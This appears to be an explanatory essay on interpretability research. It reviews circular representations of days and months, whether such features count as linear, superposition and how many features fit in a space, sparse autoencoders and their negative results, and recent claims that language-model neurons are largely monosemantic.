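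A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that occur separately. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Their coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so if x = 0.6, y must be 0.8 or −0.8, and the coordinates stay dependent however the axes are rotated. The circle also can't be split into parts that occur separately, because both coordinates are non-zero almost everywhere.

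Real data is never this clean, so Engels and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility with two scores. One is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. Out of 1,000 groups of dictionary vectors from GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30. Each forms a circle in calendar order. The researchers did not know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

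They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B 29 of 49, and both did much better with months. They moved the activation at the day's name to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

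A circle would be a convenient shape for that arithmetic. Put Monday at 0 degrees and let each day add a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. Monday is then at (1, 0), and adding four days is a rotation by 205.7 degrees:

(cos 205.7°, sin 205.7°) = (−0.90, −0.43),

which is Friday's place. Four more days bring the total to 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 degrees after a full turn, which is Tuesday. The rotation takes care of the end of the week by itself. It needs both coordinates, since Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate (0.62). A tilted line could tell all seven days apart, but moving along it would not take the model from each day to the next.

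Nanda had already found a network that works like this. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around as days of the week do. The network converts addition into rotation about a circle using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The circle is linearly encoded, but the network has to multiply coordinates to use it.

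*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition for calendar questions instead of rotating a circle of weekdays or months. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for other sums, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition prompt, the model usually output the sum, such as 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never a month. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the model had computed the sum.

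So the interventions of Engels and colleagues show that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that they rotate it. This doesn't settle the question in favor of single directions, because the shared adding mechanism also represents numbers on circles. These circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12, and steering along them changes the model's answers about months and days.

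### Linear but not one-dimensional

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied to the first version of the circles paper. He admitted that his group's earlier definition of a linear representation had treated two claims as one, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second claim was "much deeper" and broke it into two properties: features combine by addition, and they become more intense by scaling.

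A concept represented as a circle can still scale with intensity and combine with other concepts by addition. If Monday is (1, 0) in the circle's plane, a strong Monday might be (2, 0), and the model can add this to a vector for French without disturbing either. The ray from the centre through each point on the circle works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so "Monday" has a direction even though "day of the week" has no single direction. This is why linear probes and added vectors, including those for Othello-GPT, remain good evidence of linearity in Olah's sense.

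The circles therefore refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, which is how Nanda defined the hypothesis in 2022, but they are consistent with linear encoding. Engels and colleagues now agree, and call their features linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Nanda said in a July 2024 talk, two months after the circles paper, that he knew of no important non-linear exceptions. His remark is easiest to understand if he, like Olah, counted circles as linear.

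Olah also considered whether a multi-dimensional feature is just a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggested looking for continuity. If a model put midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a real two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues had some evidence of this continuity because "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly in Llama-3.1-8B and found little support for it. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a change of the same size outside the circle changed it by one to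 two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along one day's ray instead of around the circle, which looks like Olah's scaling.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, the best-known example of an irreducible feature is more reducible than it looked. On a strict reading of the definition, Monday would split off as a separate feature, because one could rotate the axes until all the Mondays, and no other day, lay on one of them. Seven separate directions would still not capture the calendar order, though. Days are also an unusually discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous ones, such as colour, for future work.

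### Curved representations

Other recent studies do find curves for quantities that vary smoothly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model keeps count of its position in a line of text so that it can break the line in time. The count has only one dimension, but the model represents it along a rippling curve in a space of several dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which nearby counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would require too many dimensions.

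Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such curves are "ubiquitous", and that moving along them smoothly changes a model's descriptions of colours and temperatures. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that steering should be about "finding the right geometry" instead of the right direction. But smooth steering can mislead. Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes between days when they intervened near the output, but abrupt steps when they intervened early and let the rest of the network respond.

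Like the circles, most of these curves are a problem only for the claim that a concept has a single direction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It studies how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. The best direction for reading the mean rotates as the mean changes, so no fixed direction works everywhere. Adding the shift for a mean to the shift for a spread also failed to predict the model's activation for a new combination of the two. If mean and spread are separate features, they fail Olah's test of combining by addition. One could save the hypothesis by treating the pair as a single two-dimensional feature, but if every failure of addition is repaired this way, the hypothesis will no longer predict much about how features combine.

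## Superposition and the search for a full list of features

The sparse-dictionary claim involves a very large set of vectors, so it requires superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. GPT-2 Small, for example, has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) in a residual stream with 768 dimensions. Nanda therefore finds superposition in the residual stream "not very surprising".

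### More features than dimensions

Under superposition, features are still directions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so any others must overlap with some of these. But the overlaps can be small, and Nanda told The Inside View that the number of directions whose dot products with one another are only 0.1 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

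In the simplest case, the network stores two features, A and B, in one dimension as h = A − B. It then reads A as h when h is positive and B as −h when h is negative.

| A | B | h | A as read | B as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The reading is perfect when only one of the two features is present, but badly wrong when both are. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, exactly one is present in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of inputs, and both are present in 0.01² = 0.01%. The scheme works 198 times for every failure. If each feature were present in 10% of inputs, the figures would be 18% and 1%, and the scheme would work only 18 times for every failure. This is why Nanda stresses that most features of language are rare.

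In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features into five numbers and reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network that also set negative outputs to zero did the same when the features were common, but it packed in more as they became rarer, at first in opposite pairs like A and B. In larger versions, features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

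Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their toy model. Nanda called it "too cute by half" and bet that most of it doesn't happen in real models, though he did expect rarer features to lead to more superposition there too. The experiment shows that superposition can arise, but it gives little evidence of how much a language model has. The toy features were also mostly independent, while features of real text often occur together, so sharing a dimension causes more interference.

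### How many features fit

Small overlaps between features can add up. If 50 other features are active and each overlaps with "French" by 0.1, the reading for French could be off by as much as 5, when its true value is at most 1. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng work out how many dimensions are enough to keep every reading within ε of its true value when there are *m* features with values between −1 and 1 and at most *k* of them are active at once.

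1. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, the total error stays below ε.
2. Random directions can keep all overlaps below a limit μ once the number of dimensions exceeds about 4 ln(m)/μ².
3. Setting μ = ε/k gives about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions.

For a million features, ten active at once and an allowed error of 0.5, this comes to about 22,000 dimensions. A billion features would need about 33,000, only 50% more. But doubling *k*, the number of active features, to 20 would quadruple the requirement to about 88,000. The three also prove that no linear scheme can do much better as *k* grows. With non-linear decoding, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to *k* instead of *k*².

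These figures are worst-case guarantees. In practice, positive and negative errors partly cancel, so a model could work with fewer dimensions. The result supports Nanda's view that linear features and superposition are compatible, but it implies that the number of features active at once is a tighter constraint than the total number of features.

Superposition also makes it harder to speak of a single direction for each feature. The vector that a model adds to represent a feature can differ from the vector that best reads it, and in some constructions the two are almost perpendicular. They have to be nearly the same only if both have lengths close to one. So a direction that works well as a probe may be the wrong one to add when steering a model.

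### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. Superposition among neurons makes some of them polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. If one neuron's activation is 2A + B and another's is A + 2B, both are polysemantic, but there are only two features in two dimensions. Twice the first activation minus the second is 3A, which isolates feature A.

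Nanda also distinguishes storing features in superposition from computing them. In the glossary he calls these "bottleneck" and "neuron" superposition, and in the 2023 interview "representational" and "computational" superposition. Storage means compressing existing features into a narrow space, such as the residual stream, and reading them back later. Computation means using a layer of neurons to compute more new features than the layer has neurons. He thought computation was intuitively harder, because changing one feature alters how a neuron responds to all the others, but he didn't know whether models actually find it harder.

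In the interview he sketches how it might work. A model could use 50 neurons to recognise the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, with each neuron also responding to 100 other people. Each neuron would add to the residual stream a little of the direction for every person it responds to. Only Yudkowsky's direction would get a contribution from all 50 neurons, so it would stand out.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found evidence of computational superposition in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained probes that could use only a few neurons, and found neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" and "blood pressure". The limit matters because a probe with access to a whole layer can detect almost any pair of words, even one the model never treats as a unit, by adding a direction for the current word to one for the previous word.

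Compound words are ideal for superposition. The same token can't complete both "social security" and "blood pressure", so the two features never occur together and the 0.01% in the earlier calculation becomes zero, which also makes compound words an unusually easy case. Nanda found it "kind of embarrassing" that work on them was basically the first real case study of superposition in language models.

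### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, one should be able to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations for this purpose. Its first half turns an activation into a long list of numbers, one for each unit, or "latent", and sets the negative ones to zero. Its second half multiplies each number by a learned vector and adds up the results. Training minimises

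(error in reconstructing the activation)² + λ × (sum of the latents' values),

where λ sets how heavily to penalise the use of many latents. Some versions impose a fixed limit instead.

The penalty is necessary because superposition makes the decomposition ambiguous. In the example with two features in one dimension, h = 0.3 could come from A = 0.3 alone or from A = 0.8 with B = 0.5. Both reconstruct h exactly, but their penalties are 0.3λ and 1.3λ, so the SAE learns to produce the first. This is usually correct if features are rare, but it is wrong whenever both features are present.

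Nanda was optimistic about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in mid-2024. That July his team released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, for other researchers to use. Anthropic had already trained an SAE with 34 million latents on one of its models and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. One hope was "enumerative safety", or listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones such as deception. Nanda had called this idea ambitious in 2022.

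### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who was working on SAEs in Nanda's team, argued in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024) that the plan to catalogue features depends on much more than the existence of many linear ones. He thought there was good evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent some or many features as directions. A complete catalogue requires the strong form, which says that they represent all or nearly all features this way. It also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together, these two requirements make up the strong feature hypothesis.

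Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough latents could learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This longer list would describe the model worse than the six directions would. In the extreme, an SAE could learn one latent for every example in its training data.

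Smith also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can have tacit knowledge, meaning that it knows something without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a deep search through possible games favoured it. Some part of the program must represent the choice, but perhaps no part represents the reason. A language model could similarly pursue a goal through many separate habits, with no "goal" direction for a catalogue of features to include. However, AlphaZero runs its search outside its neural network, and Smith doubts that language models contain a literal tree search, so the example shows that tacit knowledge is possible but doesn't establish that language models have much of it.

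One reader replied that researchers can't tell with existing techniques whether the strong form of the linear hypothesis is false, or true but with features that people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure that clearly does some job in the model but doesn't fit a description in terms of directions would count against the strong form. He offered the circular features as evidence against the one-dimensional version. He conceded that people could always rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

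Smith accepted that many researchers had more nuanced opinions than the strong view, but he argued that they still assumed it in their methods, for instance when they scored SAE latents by how easily people could interpret them one at a time. In a later review of *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he judged that he had been right and had anticipated a shift in the field.

### What the tests found

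Three studies from early 2025, all with Nanda as a co-author, then lowered expectations. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tested whether SAE latents could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect on both kinds of prompt. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

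The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes generalised worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded useful, linearly readable information. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 classification datasets and tested probes under four difficult conditions: too little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, they should help most under such conditions. Probes on SAE latents beat standard methods on some datasets. But when the researchers used a selection procedure to choose a method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve results over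 standard methods alone.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. To test whether the latents were basic, they trained a second SAE on the learned vectors of the first. A latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which is close to Smith's worry about red circles. An SAE with more latents can find new information, but it can also give combinations of existing features their own latents.

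None of these results is evidence against linear encoding. In the DeepMind study, the method that beat the SAE was a linear probe, which works only if the concept is linearly readable. The first two studies are mainly evidence against SAEs as a tool. The third is evidence against the idea that SAEs find the one correct dictionary. Activations could still be approximately sparse sums in several equally good ways, and a better method might find a preferred set. The results fit Nanda's pessimism in 2025 about ever recovering a model's full dictionary.

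### Are neurons cleaner than they looked?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Chris Olah on some of the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image model InceptionV1.

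His best evidence against superposition also comes from image models. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had several neurons. If superposition explained polysemantic neurons, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. He blames the original model's confusing late layers on its architecture and on weak tools.

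Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. He argues that many apparent mixtures are related meanings that a neuron picked up during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one considers.

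Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, so it looks polysemantic only if its output is ignored. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

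This finding conflicts with Nanda's sketch of the Yudkowsky neurons, each of which would add the directions of a hundred other people whenever it was active. It may not rule the sketch out, because a hundred tiny contributions are harder to notice than two large ones. But Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge may therefore be spread over many neurons without being mixed with unrelated knowledge.

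This may not make whole models easy to understand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In one model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on increased loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

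Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is also unconvinced, and estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing how millions of them work together.

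If the claims about language models hold up, they would considerably change Nanda's view of neurons. He had largely rejected the idea that each neuron in a transformer represents a feature, though in 2022 he already thought this was mostly true of InceptionV1. The claims would also weaken the case for computational superposition. They would not affect the linear representation hypothesis, because a neuron is itself a direction.

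Superposition in storage would probably remain too. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072), and each adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. If even a tenth of those neurons stood for distinct concepts, the residual stream would have to hold almost five times as many features as it has dimensions.

Neurons would also provide a dictionary of known size, with no need to train an SAE. Its practical value looks mixed so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A complete list of neurons would still not fully list a model's knowledge if some of it is tacit in Smith's sense.
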